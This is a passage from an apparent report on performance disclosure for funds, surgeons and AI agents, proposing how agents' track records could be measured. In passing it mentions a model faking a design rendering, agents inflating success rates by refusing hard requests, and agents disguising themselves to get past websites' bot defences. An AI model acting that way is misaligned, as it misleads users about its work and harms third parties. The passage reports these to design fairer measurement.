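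The gross and net figures must also use the same period and method. *Marketing Compliance* (2026), a set of answers from SEC staff, explains how private funds could get around this when they borrow to buy an asset and collect their investors' money later, as they sometimes do. Suppose a fund buys an asset for $100 and sells it two years later for $121, a return of 10% a year. If the fund borrows the $100 for the first year, the investors' own money is invested for only one year and earns 21%, ignoring interest on the loan. Since February 2024 the staff have maintained that an adviser cannot show a gross return measured from the purchase next to a net return measured from when the investors paid in, because the mismatch could make it look as if there were no fees.

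Advisers that advertise the performance of any portfolio other than a private fund must give equal prominence to its results over 1, 5 and 10 years, or over its whole life if that is shorter. The periods must end no earlier than the last calendar year-end, although SEC staff allow advisers about a month to calculate the new figures. These requirements stop an adviser with a long record from advertising only its best years.

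The protection is weaker for a new portfolio. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes a Reddit user who let ChatGPT manage a portfolio of shares in very small companies. At first the portfolio was nearly 30% ahead of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, but it was about 24% behind by the twelfth week and about 35% behind by late October 2025. The Marketing Rule does not apply to a hobbyist, but an adviser with this record could have ended the figures on a flattering date, because the rule permits any end date since the previous December.

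### Selected investments and changes in staff guidance

An adviser that shows the results of only part of a portfolio must provide the results of the whole portfolio or offer to do so promptly, according to a summary on LexBlog. Without this condition, an adviser that bought twenty shares could advertise only the three that doubled. Advisers that run several portfolios in much the same way also cannot show just the successful ones, though they may leave some out if this does not materially improve the result.

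SEC staff relaxed their approach to partial results in March 2025. Until then, an adviser that showed the gross return on a single investment also had to calculate a net return for it, which meant working out that investment's share of the fees on the whole portfolio. Staff now accept the gross return without a net return for that investment if the adviser labels it clearly and shows the whole portfolio's gross and net returns at least as prominently. The whole portfolio's returns must cover the entire period that the partial result covers.

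The same guidance covers measures such as volatility and the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return in excess of a safe asset's, divided by the portfolio's volatility. An adviser can now publish these without recalculating them after fees, if it meets similar conditions. *SEC Staff Reverses Some “Gross/Net” Marketing Rule Guidance* (Bergen, Phillips and Bintinger, 2025) describes the changes as significant relief for advisers. The changes also make it easier to show risk next to return, although the rule does not require a measure of risk.

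In January 2026 the staff issued guidance for advisers whose new clients will pay higher fees than past clients did. If a portfolio earned 8% before fees and past clients paid 0.5%, its net return was 7.5%, but a new client paying 1.5% would have kept only 6.5%. According to a footnote in the 2021 document, the adviser must use the higher fee in such cases. The staff now think that whether the adviser must do so depends on the whole advertisement, including its disclosures, and that advisers can show the effect of the higher fee in other ways. As a result, two advisers with identical portfolios and fees could advertise different net returns. Staff guidance has no legal force, but it shows how the staff interpret the rule.

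Advertisements may also contain testimonials, paid endorsements and outside ratings if they meet certain conditions, including disclosure. These conditions make it harder to pass off a paid recommendation as an independent opinion. SEC examiners issued an alert about compliance with these conditions in December 2025, according to Vedder's *SEC Staff's Latest Marketing Rule Risk*.

### Hypothetical results and inherited records

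Hypothetical performance means results that no real client received, such as model portfolio results, target returns and back-tests of a strategy on past market data. An accurate back-test can still mislead. Suppose an adviser creates 1,000 strategies at random, and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year. The chance that a given strategy beats the market ten years in a row is 1 in 1,024, so the adviser can expect to find about one perfect ten-year record by luck. Readers of an advertisement that showed only that record would not know about the other 999 strategies.

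The Marketing Rule allows advisers to advertise hypothetical performance only if they have procedures to ensure that it is relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals. They must also explain the assumptions, risks and limitations. The SEC expected these conditions to keep such figures out of advertisements for the general public. The rule usually exempts one-to-one messages, but it generally covers those containing hypothetical results unless the investor asked for the results or is investing in a private fund. Results from the simulated tests that Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest for AI agents would count as hypothetical performance under the rule.

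The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokers under a separate set of rules. The SEC has approved changes to these rules that will let brokers show targeted returns, according to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026). Firms that are both brokers and advisers may have an advantage because they already have experience with the Marketing Rule, though a securities lawyer warns that the two sets of rules are not identical.

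An adviser can sometimes advertise results that its staff achieved at a previous firm. The people mainly responsible for those results must now manage accounts at the new firm, and the old and new accounts must be similar enough for the record to be useful. The adviser must include all similar accounts, unless leaving some out would not materially raise the result, and must disclose that the results come from another firm. A firm therefore cannot hire one junior analyst and claim the record of the whole team she left.

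Advisers must keep their advertisements and the records behind their performance calculations, generally for five years, so that the returns they publish can be reconstructed. The SEC plans to revise its record-keeping requirements, particularly for electronic communications, according to K&L Gates' *The SEC's New Rulemaking Agenda* (2026). The law firm hopes the changes will clarify which records of AI use advisers must keep.

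### Cases against automated and AI-branded advisers

The SEC does not approve an adviser's figures before publication, so enforcement comes after clients have seen the claims. The SEC had proposed requiring advisers to review and approve their own advertisements in advance, but it dropped this requirement from the final rule.

| Firm and date | Claim | SEC's finding | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, August 2023 | "Annualized" returns of up to 2,700% on a crypto strategy | The figure was hypothetical and assumed that three weeks' results would continue for a year; Titan also lacked the required procedures | $850,000 penalty, plus about $192,000 in repaid gains and interest |
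| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to help choose investments | Delphia did not have the AI capabilities it described | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered expert AI forecasts | The claims were false or misleading | $175,000 penalty |
| Rimar Capital, October 2024 | It had an AI-driven platform for trading stocks and crypto | Rimar misrepresented the platform while raising nearly $4 million from investors | $310,000 in penalties, including those for two individuals |

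Titan, Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case against Titan was the first under the new Marketing Rule. In September 2023 the SEC penalised nine more advisers for advertising hypothetical performance on their websites without having the required procedures.

Annualising can distort a short record, as it did in Titan's figure. A gain of about 21% in three weeks, repeated for a whole year, would turn $1,000 into about $28,000, a gain of 2,700%. The Form N-1A formula gives the same answer if n is 3/52, so a standard formula does little to prevent this distortion without a minimum period. A fund must have at least one full calendar year of returns before they appear in the prospectus's bar chart and table.

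In the Delphia and Global Predictions cases, the SEC objected mainly to false descriptions of the technology. Even an accurate table of returns would not have shown that Delphia's AI did not work as advertised.

In an older case, the hedge fund manager BlueCrest Capital let a trading algorithm manage a significant share of its clients' money without telling them that the algorithm was doing worse than the firm's human traders. Debevoise notes that BlueCrest referred only vaguely to "quantitative strategies" and did not disclose problems such as higher volatility and delayed trades. In 2020, BlueCrest agreed to pay $170 million. Its investors needed a comparison between the algorithm and the human traders, which a broad market index could not have provided.

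The SEC may be preparing to enforce the Marketing Rule more actively. InvestmentNews' *SEC Marketing Rule* (2026) describes compliance with it as a priority for the agency. Nicodemus's *By creating a new AI and exams position, SEC may be ramping* (2026) describes a new SEC post for AI and examinations as a possible sign of more enforcement.

Debevoise points out that the operator of a paid AI tool that gives investment advice could have to register as an investment adviser. A registered operator would have to follow the Marketing Rule when advertising the tool's returns. The rule would not apply to a developer advertising its AI travel agent's record on missed flights.

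## What performance disclosure has changed

The Department of Labor introduced its disclosure rule to help plan members make informed decisions about their savings. *Out of Sight No More?* (2021), by Mathias Kronlund, Veronika Pool, Clemens Sialm and Irina Stefanescu, compares flows of money between 401(k) options before and after the rule took effect in 2012, and finds that members became more sensitive to fees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives the size of the effect in *401(k) Plans* (2024). Under the new rule, an increase of one standard deviation in a fund's expense ratio made it 8 percentage points more likely that members would take more money out of the fund than they put in. The effect was stronger in plans with large average contributions and weaker in plans with many options.

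Members also paid more attention to short-term returns. This is less encouraging, because moving to the fund with the best return last year usually does not help a saver, while leaving an expensive fund usually does.

### Plan members and their employers

Fees in 401(k) plans have fallen since 2012, but the disclosure rules may have contributed little to the decline. For its 2024 report, GAO interviewed 13 groups, including service providers, research organisations and consultants. Ten did not believe that the rules had measurably lowered fees, and three pointed out that fees were already falling before 2012. They gave more weight to lawsuits, new technology and competition. A subheading in InvestmentNews' *401(k) fee disclosures have improved transparency, though clarity still a concern* (2024) nevertheless credits the rules with lower fees. The 13 groups were not a representative sample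 and were giving opinions, so their answers cannot settle what caused the decline.

Disclosure may also have worked indirectly. Six groups said employers may choose cheaper funds to avoid lawsuits over fees. Three said the disclosures may contribute to those lawsuits, and one of them explained that lawyers can now find the fees more easily. A companion rule requires service providers to tell employers what they charge. Four groups said some employers had not fully known what they were paying before that rule, and five said it had helped employers manage their plans. Another group described the members who do read their disclosures as a "watchdog" for everyone else in the plan.

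Many members cannot use the figures they receive. The survey in GAO's *401(K) Retirement Plans* (2021) tested 1,004 members on excerpts from large plans' disclosures. Almost 40% did not fully understand the fee information, 45% could not use it to work out what an investment would cost them, and 41% wrongly believed that they paid no fees. GAO weighted the results to represent all 401(k) members, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points, but the response rate was only 17%. If people who avoid financial paperwork also avoid surveys about it, actual understanding may be lower.

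GAO recommended that the Department of Labor require a benchmark for fees as well as for returns, such as the average fee of comparable funds. A member could then see that a 0.60% fee is expensive for one kind of fund and cheap for another. Italy's government already provides an online tool with such a benchmark. As of its 2024 report, GAO was still waiting for the Department to act on its recommendations.

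Even a member who understands the chart may never act on it. *Plan Design and Participant Behavior in Defined Contribution Retirement Plans* (Reuter, 2024) reviews several studies of inertia. In one large plan in the 1990s, 87.6% of accounts had no trades in a given year. Another study found that employers' changes to the menu caused most of the movement of money between options. At one large company, the choice of default fund mattered far more to new employees' investments than any table of returns. After the company began to enrol them automatically, the share who put all their contributions into the default fund rose from 6.4% to 80%.

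Members can still choose badly from a good menu. Reuter describes an analysis of plans run by the fund company Vanguard, which found that about 94% of plans let members build an efficient portfolio from the funds on offer. Most members did not, and the researchers estimated that poorly built portfolios could cost them as much as a fifth of their retirement wealth over 35 years.

### Four funds that track the same index

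It is hard to tell whether a disclosure has improved investment choices, because most of those choices have no answer that is right for everyone. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, avoided this problem by asking 730 people to divide a hypothetical $10,000 among four real funds that all tracked the S&P 500. Such funds earn almost identical returns before fees, and the researchers handled the investments themselves, so no participant could benefit from a fund company's advice or customer service. The best choice was therefore to put everything in the fund with the lowest fees.

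The participants were 391 Harvard staff, 252 Wharton business school students (almost all studying for an MBA) and 87 others, mostly college students. Their payment depended on how the funds later performed. For each staff member, choosing the best portfolio instead of the worst was worth about $94.

Everyone received the funds' prospectuses. Some people also received a one-page sheet of fees, and others a one-page sheet of past returns. The table shows the average fees on the portfolios they chose.

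| Group | Cheapest fund | Random choice | Prospectuses only | With fee sheet | With returns sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard staff | $255 | $431 | $456 | $432 | $450 |
| MBA students | $309 | $443 | $421 | $366 | $440 |
| College students | $309 | $443 | $431 | $410 | $486 |

Staff who had only the prospectuses paid more than they would have by choosing at random. The fee sheet helped, especially among MBA students, but 81% of MBA students who received it still failed to minimise their fees, as did 90% of staff and college students. Most of them could see which fund was cheapest but did not act on it.

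The returns sheet led the college students to pay $55 more on average. It listed each fund's annual return over the longest period in its prospectus. For the students, that was the period since the fund began, and the funds had begun at different times. One of the expensive funds started in March 1997, when the S&P 500 stood at 757, and had returned 5.9% a year. The cheapest started in October 1998, when the index stood at 1,047, and had returned 1.3% a year. The difference in returns came almost entirely from the starting dates, which the sheet displayed along with the standard warning about past performance.

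Choi and colleagues deliberately picked funds so that those with high fees had the highest long-run returns. Their experiment therefore shows how people respond to a misleading comparison, but not how often they see one on a real fund menu. The retirement chart's standard periods reduce the risk, but the invented 2050 fund's 8.6% return "since January 2019" would encourage the same mistake.

Participants who chose expensive portfolios were less confident in their choices and more willing to change them on professional advice. This suggests a recommendation might have helped them more than additional data.

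### Shorter documents and stronger warnings

In early 2008 the SEC was considering a summary prospectus of two to four pages, because most investors did not read the full document. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals’ Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) tested the proposal on 186 Harvard staff. Each person invested two hypothetical portfolios of $100,000, one in stock funds and one in bond funds, and was paid based on the results. A third received full prospectuses, a third received summaries, and the rest received summaries and could request the full versions.

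People who received the shorter documents spent an average of 22.5 minutes on their decisions, compared with 31.2 minutes for the others. But they chose funds with similar fees and past returns, and they were no more confident that they had chosen well.

Half the participants were investing for only one month, so they had a strong reason to avoid funds that charge for buying or selling. They nevertheless chose funds whose charges averaged 3%, about 2 percentage points more than the lowest available. To make up for an extra 2% charge within a month, a fund would have to grow faster than the alternative at a yearly rate of:

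(1/0.98)¹² − 1 = 27%

Beshears and colleagues concluded that participants either did not understand the charges or did not take them into account, and the summary did not correct this.

Regulators have also relied on warnings. *Worthless Warnings?* (Mercer, Palmiter and Taha, 2010) tested the SEC's required statement that past performance does not guarantee future results. People saw advertisements for funds with high past returns; some advertisements had no warning, and others displayed it more or less prominently (CBS News, *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*). The standard warning affected neither people's willingness to invest nor the returns they expected. A blunter statement that high returns generally do not last worked better, although the experiment measured people's intentions rather than their actual investments. A later study, summarised in USC Marshall School of Business' *No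 Guarantee* (2021), also found the standard warning ineffective.

Experience does not seem to stop people from choosing funds by their past returns. *Persistence is futile*, by Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, reports three experiments with 1,600 participants, who each made sixty investment decisions and saw the result every time. They kept choosing funds with high recent returns, even though they had the chance to learn that this did not work. The standard warning did not help 400 experienced investors in one experiment or 596 non-investors in another. The non-investors did respond to a message highlighting the benefits of low-fee funds.

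The standard warning may fail because it casts doubt on past performance without telling readers which figure to use instead. Some readers may also misread the fees. Leeds University Business School's *'Past performance' disclaimer does not lead to good investment decisions* reports that the researchers suspected some participants took a high fee as a sign of quality.

Palmiter and Taha, two of the scholars behind the 2010 experiment, went further in *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising* (2012). They argue that the SEC should at least require a stronger warning and should seriously consider banning advertisements of past performance, as it once did. A ban would push investors to look at costs and risk, but it would be the opposite of what Clatterbuck and colleagues want for AI agents. The case for copying financial disclosure therefore depends on whether an agent's past results are more informative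 than a fund's.

### Israel's ban on one-month returns

Laboratory experiments can miss how people treat their own savings. A rule change in Israel provided a test with real money. In 2010, the country's retirement-fund regulator banned funds from displaying returns for periods shorter than 12 months. Until then, the funds had prominently displayed one-month returns.

Savers lost no information, because they could still calculate last month's return from two longer ones:

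one-month return = (1 + 13-month return) / (1 + return over the first 12 of those months) − 1

Only the display of returns had changed, since the last month's return could still be calculated. If a fund earned 10% over 13 months and 8% over the first 12, it earned 1.10/1.08 − 1 = 1.9% in the last month.

*The Display of Information and Household Investment Behavior* (Shaton, 2017) compared the retirement funds with Israeli mutual funds, which had a different regulator and could still show one-month returns. Before the ban, more money had gone into retirement funds that did well the previous month. Afterwards this effect almost disappeared, and trading in retirement funds fell by 30% relative to the mutual funds. Savers also moved toward riskier funds. For a fund one standard deviation more volatile than another, monthly inflows rose by about 20% and outflows fell by about 10%.

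Shaton's explanation for the extra risk is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they see losses more often when they look at short periods. Suppose a fund's yearly returns average 6% with a standard deviation of 15%. If its returns follow a normal distribution and one month does not affect the next, it will lose money in about 45% of months but only about 34% of years. A saver who sees only yearly figures will think the same fund is safer.

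The two groups of funds had different tax rules, and savers usually paid a 35% penalty for withdrawing early from a retirement fund. Another event that affected only retirement funds could therefore have contributed to the result, although the two groups followed similar trends before the ban. A field experiment that Shaton cites did not find that people take more risk when they see returns over longer periods.

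Shaton roughly estimates that the change would raise an average 30-year-old's savings at retirement by 10% to 20%, but does not argue that savers had been choosing badly before. Someone who needs her money soon might be worse off in a riskier fund. The study shows that whoever decides how to display a record can change how much risk people take without changing the results in it.

### Whether past winners keep winning

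Performance figures are useful for choosing a fund only if they help predict its future performance. Mark Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997), the best-known study of this question, covers US stock funds from 1962 to 1993, including those that had closed. Carhart sorted the funds into ten groups each year by their return in the previous year. The top group then beat the bottom group by about 8 percentage points a year, which looks like strong evidence that some managers are better than others.

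The size of the companies whose shares the funds held, together with the tendency of recently rising shares to keep rising for a while, accounted for 4.6 points of the gap. Differences in expense ratios accounted for 0.7 points and trading costs for about 1 point. That left less than 2 points that differences in ability might explain, and the clearest sign of lasting differences was that the worst funds kept performing badly. A long record is therefore more useful for identifying funds to avoid than for choosing managers to follow.

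S&P Dow Jones Indices regularly updates its Persistence Scorecard, which tracks whether leading funds stay ahead of their peers. If rankings were pure luck, a fund in the top quarter would have a 1 in 256 chance of staying there for all of the next four years. The scorecards have generally shown that few leading stock funds stay on top for long. S&P has a commercial interest in this finding because it licenses indexes to index funds that compete with active managers, but Carhart's results are consistent with it.

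One reason is that skill is small compared with luck. Suppose a manager's true average advantage over the market is 1 percentage point a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. After ten years, the standard error of her average is 5/√10, or about 1.6 points, which is larger than her advantage. Her advantage may also shrink if other investors copy her methods, or if savers who notice her record give her more money than she can invest equally well.

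Other features of a fund are more stable. Its fee is known in advance and usually changes little from year to year. Its volatility depends largely on what it holds, so a stock fund that fluctuated more than a bond fund last year will very probably do so again next year. The retirement chart nevertheless omits volatility.

### How fund companies can improve a record

A record can also mislead by omitting funds that have closed, which is called survivorship bias. Suppose a company runs ten funds, five returning 8% a year and five returning 2%, for an average of 5%. If it closes three of the weaker funds and averages only the remaining seven, the average rises to 6.3%, although no investor has earned any more. Carhart, Jennifer Carpenter, Anthony Lynch and David Musto measured this bias for US funds in *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002). The bias added only 0.07 percentage points a year to average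 returns in one-year samples, but 1 point in samples longer than fifteen years.

Researchers correct for survivorship bias by keeping closed funds in their data up to the date of closure. A retirement plan's performance chart covers only the current options, so a member cannot see how many disappointing funds her employer has already removed.

A company can also start several small funds with its own money, wait a few years and open only the successful ones to investors. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Richard Evans, 2010) found that these funds outperformed others by 3.5%, adjusted for risk, while they were private, and attracted more money when they opened. Their advantage then disappeared. The practice is like picking one perfect back-test from a thousand random strategies, except that the returns are real. Evans found that leaving out the early part of every fund's record removed the bias,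 but leaving out small funds did not.

A fund can also make its returns look better by choosing an unsuitable benchmark. Suppose that shares in large companies return 8% and shares in small companies return 12%. A fund that buys small companies and earns 11% has done worse than its own market, but it appears to have won by 3 percentage points if it compares itself with an index of large companies. Berk Sensoy found in 2009 that almost a third of actively managed US stock funds named a benchmark in their prospectuses that did not match their holdings. Investors still rewarded funds for beating these benchmarks, which gave fund companies a reason to keep them.

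More recently, Kevin Mullally and Andrea Rossi found in *Moving the Goalposts?* that funds tended to add benchmark indexes with low past returns and drop those with high ones, which made their own past performance look better. The SEC requires funds that change indexes to show both the old one and the new one, so readers who look for the change can see it. Its stricter definition of a broad index also limits which indexes funds can choose.

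### Surgeons' report cards

A fund's published returns don't depend on how difficult its investors are to serve. Medical results depend heavily on the patients, so doctors can improve their records by choosing easier patients, an option fund managers lack.

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere.

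The danger is easy to see with invented numbers. A surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and on 20 very sick patients with a 15% risk. Her expected death rate is:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%

If she stops accepting the very sick patients, the rate drops to 2%, though her skill hasn't changed. Some of the people she turns away may die without an operation that would have been worth the risk.

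Dranove and colleagues found evidence of this. After the report cards appeared, surgeons in the two states operated on healthier patients. The number of operations rose, but the increase was among less ill patients. Patients also became better matched with hospitals, which was a benefit, but on balance costs rose and health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end only a few years after publication began, so the researchers could not tell whether surgeons and patients later adapted.

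The usual remedy is risk adjustment, which compares a surgeon's death rate with the rate expected for patients of the same age and condition. Both states already adjusted their figures. But a surgeon who examines a patient can notice signs of frailty missing from the data, and can improve her adjusted score by refusing patients who are sicker than the data show. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by following everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated, so a surgeon could not improve the results by turning patients away.

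### What carries over to AI agents

The people who choose an AI agent are much like the people who choose a fund, so most of the evidence about readers of fund reports should apply to them. Many will not read a report, and others will misread it. An agent preinstalled on a phone will probably attract more users than one with a better record that they have to look for, just as the default fund attracts most new savers. Reporting all agents' figures for the same period and kind of task would help prevent the mistake that Choi and colleagues observed with starting dates. If a warning is needed, it should direct readers to a better figure.

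The evidence from Israel is relevant to how often agents' track records should be published. An AI travel agent's weekly rate of missed flights would fluctuate with the weather, and users who watched it might abandon a good agent after a bad week or choose an overly cautious one. A yearly rate would be steadier but would take longer to show that an agent had got worse.

Surgeons' report cards may be a closer model than fund records for agents that can decline a task. An agent that hands every complicated itinerary back to its user could have an excellent record on the trips it books. A report could count every request, including those the agent refused or abandoned, as Dranove and colleagues counted every heart attack. Developers could also inflate their records the way fund companies have, by testing many versions privately or dropping failed ones from their averages.

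The evidence on persistence may apply least well to agents. A fund manager has to outdo other investors looking for the same underpriced shares, and her success attracts imitators who make further success harder. An agent that reads fare rules correctly does not make them harder to read next time. A popular travel agent also completes thousands of bookings a year, so luck should average out more quickly than in a fund's returns. An agent's error rate could therefore persist much better than a fund's return above its benchmark.

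There are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. A single fault could affect thousands of bookings at once, and users may start to give a reliable agent harder tasks. An agent's record may also be more predictable on some measures than on others. An investment agent's rate of mistaken orders might be stable from year to year while its returns relative to the market are as unpredictable as any fund manager's. Researchers could test the hypothesis much as Carhart tested funds. They would rank agents by their errors in one period and check whether the same agents do best on comparable tasks in the next, keeping withdrawn agents in the data.

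## What to measure for an AI agent, and against what benchmark

A fund has one natural outcome, money. Investors differ about risk, but they all want a higher return after fees, so the SEC could write one formula for nearly every fund. An AI travel agent's outcomes include flights, hotel rooms, credit card charges and hours spent in airports. No formula for combining these suits every traveller, so whoever designs a track record for agents must first decide which outcomes to count.

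### Choosing the outcomes

A track-record report needs to define the task narrowly. "Travel booking" covers both a return flight between two cities and a three-week trip through five countries, and an agent that mostly receives simple requests will have a better record for that reason alone. A category such as "return trips within one country" gives users a fairer comparison.

The choice of unit can also change the result. Suppose an agent books flights that each have a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of one another. The chance that something goes wrong on a trip with four flights is:

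1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

The best unit to measure is usually whatever the user requests. The traveller asked for a trip, and nearly 4% of such trips will go wrong, even though a developer could truthfully publish the 1% figure.

Failures per unit are also easier to compare than units per failure. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, illustrates this with two self-driving systems. The first drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with a benchmark of 750,000, and the second drives 500,000, compared with a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

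Someone other than the agent has to check whether it succeeded. The Decoder describes a design project in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faked a rendering, which a reviewer could detect only by inspecting the geometry of the 3D model. Some tasks can be checked automatically. The test behind Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* compares the final state of the software with fixed criteria, without using a language model as a judge. When an agent books a trip, the check has to wait until the traveller is home, because a booking that looks correct when it is made can still fail during the trip.

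The user spends time as well as paying the price and the agent's fee. If she has to check every booking for mistakes, the agent may save her very little work.

Severe failures need their own line in the report. Suppose an agent saves its users $20 on each of 999 trips and loses $5,000 on one by booking a flight to the wrong country. The average saving is still $14.98 per trip, which looks good. The developer should define severe failures before the reporting period begins, for example as any loss above $1,000 or any night a traveller spends stranded. Otherwise it could adjust the definition to exclude the failures that occurred.

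Harm to third parties also needs a separate count, because users may never notice it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, a regular survey of 30 leading agents. At least six of them use code and internet addresses designed to imitate human browsing and get past websites' defences against bots. If an agent buys a scarce concert ticket this way, the purchase is a success for its user, but the ticket seller and the other buyers may consider it harmful.

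The table shows how these choices might look for three kinds of agent.

| | Travel agent | Shopping agent | Investment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One trip requested | One purchase requested | One account for returns, one order for errors |
| Success | The traveller completes the trip she asked for, within budget | The right item arrives at the agreed price | The agent keeps to its mandate and places orders correctly |
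| Cost to the user | Fares, fees and time spent checking | Price, delivery and returns | Fees, trading costs and tax |
| Severe failure | A traveller stranded overnight | A large purchase the user never approved | A loss beyond the agreed limit |
| Harm to others | Restaurant tables that nobody uses | Bulk buying of scarce tickets | Orders that distort the price of a small company's shares |

An investment agent needs two units because its returns depend heavily on the market, while its order errors depend mostly on the agent.

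### Requests that an agent does not finish

An AI agent can raise its success rate by turning down hard tasks, as surgeons did by operating on healthier patients. If two AI travel agents receive equally difficult sets of 1,000 requests, the one that turns down more of the hard requests can report a higher success rate.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 250 | 20 |
| Abandoned partway | 50 | 30 |
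| Finished by the developer's staff | 100 | 50 |
| Finished alone, correct | 588 | 846 |
| Finished alone, wrong | 12 | 54 |
| **Correct, as a share of trips finished alone** | **98.0%** | **94.0%** |
| **Correct, as a share of all requests** | **58.8%** | **84.6%** |

Agent A's developer would prefer to advertise the 98%, but a request to Agent A has only a 59% chance of producing a correct trip without human help, compared with 85% for Agent B.

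Even with the larger denominator, Agent B is not better for everyone, because it makes 54 wrong bookings per 1,000 requests while Agent A makes 12. A cautious traveller might happily book a difficult trip herself to avoid a wrong booking. A refusal takes a few minutes of the user's time, but an abandoned request can leave her with a flight she has paid for and no hotel. The report should therefore give all five counts as well as the overall rate.

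Some refusals are correct, such as refusing an illegal request. A developer could list these separately but still count them in the total, so that readers can see whether the category grows suspiciously large. The developer could do the same with requests that users cancel, since some users cancel because the agent is doing badly.

Rescued tasks are already a problem in software tests. Zapier scores Claude Fable 5.1 at 31.4% on its office automation test. When the model's safety filter blocked a step, another model, Claude Opus 5, completed it. Opus 5 handled 260 of the 657 tasks, or about 40%. The score includes the work Opus 5 completed, but the listed cost per task covers only Fable 5.1. Zapier explains this in a note, so a careful reader can tell that the two models together cost more than the table shows.

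People also rescue agents, usually at a higher cost than a second model. A developer whose staff finish one request in ten may be unable to keep up the service if the number of users grows tenfold. A success rate that includes rescued tasks describes what users get now, but the rate without them is needed to see what the agent can do by itself.

### Four possible benchmarks

A rate of 54 wrong bookings per 1,000 requests means little without a benchmark. One possible benchmark is the error rate of a person doing the same task. This comparison helps someone decide whether to use an AI agent at all, but the result depends on which person the developer chooses, since a professional travel agent may make far fewer mistakes than a tired parent booking a holiday.

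The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid freelancer delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent's share rose from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The share does not show whether a client would accept slightly worse work at a much lower price. Human results are also hard to find for most everyday tasks, because nobody systematically records things like how often people book the wrong flight for themselves.

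A simple fixed rule is an inexpensive benchmark. For travel, it might be "buy the cheapest refundable fare with at least two hours between flights". Comparing the agent with the rule shows whether the agent's judgement adds anything, much as comparing an active manager with an index fund does. Suppose fares would have averaged $420 under the rule and averaged $410 with the agent, with the same number of missed connections. If the agent charges $15 a trip, its users would have been $5 a trip better off with the rule.

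The fixed rule's results are hypothetical, since no one travelled on the fares it would have picked. Published flight delays would show most of the missed connections, but hotel quality or a lost bag would be much harder to reconstruct. A developer could also choose a rule that is easy to beat. To prevent this, an outside body could write the rule before the period begins, much as the retirement-plan disclosure rule generally stops a fund company from running the index its fund is compared with.

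The average of rival agents is most useful to someone who has already decided to use an agent, but it cannot show whether any of them is good enough. An agent with 54 wrong bookings per 1,000 looks excellent if its rivals average 90, even if most travellers would make fewer mistakes booking for themselves.

Rival agents may also fail at the same time. The University of Cambridge reports that nearly all the non-Chinese agents in the AI Agent Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. If a fault in one of these models made many AI travel agents worse in the same month, their average would worsen too, and each affected agent would look normal compared with that average.

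Developers often compare a new agent with its own earlier version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Existing users can use this comparison to judge whether an update is likely to help them, and a published series of such comparisons would show when an update made the agent worse. The comparison is of little help to someone choosing between companies, because a poor agent can improve a lot and still be poor.

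The tasks must also stay the same. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a test that the research group Epoch AI built from its own work. They removed a chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one attempt. This keeps the test challenging, but a later model's average would have been higher with the easy task included.

For most consumer agents, a fixed rule is the most practical benchmark to require, because anyone can apply it to the same requests. Human performance is a more informative benchmark where good records of it exist. The average for rival agents and the results of the agent's earlier versions are better as additional columns.

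### Waymo's crash record

Driving is one of the few tasks with good records of human performance, and Waymo has used them to publish the fullest track record of any AI system that acts on its own. It covers 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

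Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, and it leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven relatively few freeway miles.

It then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose people have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If a robotaxi does 70% of its driving downtown, the matched human rate is:

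0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1

Without this step, a company could lower its crash rate simply by moving its cars to quiet streets.

The next adjustment is for crashes that never reach the police. The federal road safety regulator requires Waymo to report every crash with an alleged injury, but estimates that people don't report about 32% of theirs to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for this. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would be about 74%. Waymo's airbag figures use no such correction and still show 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

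Finally, the company counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
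|---|---|---|---|
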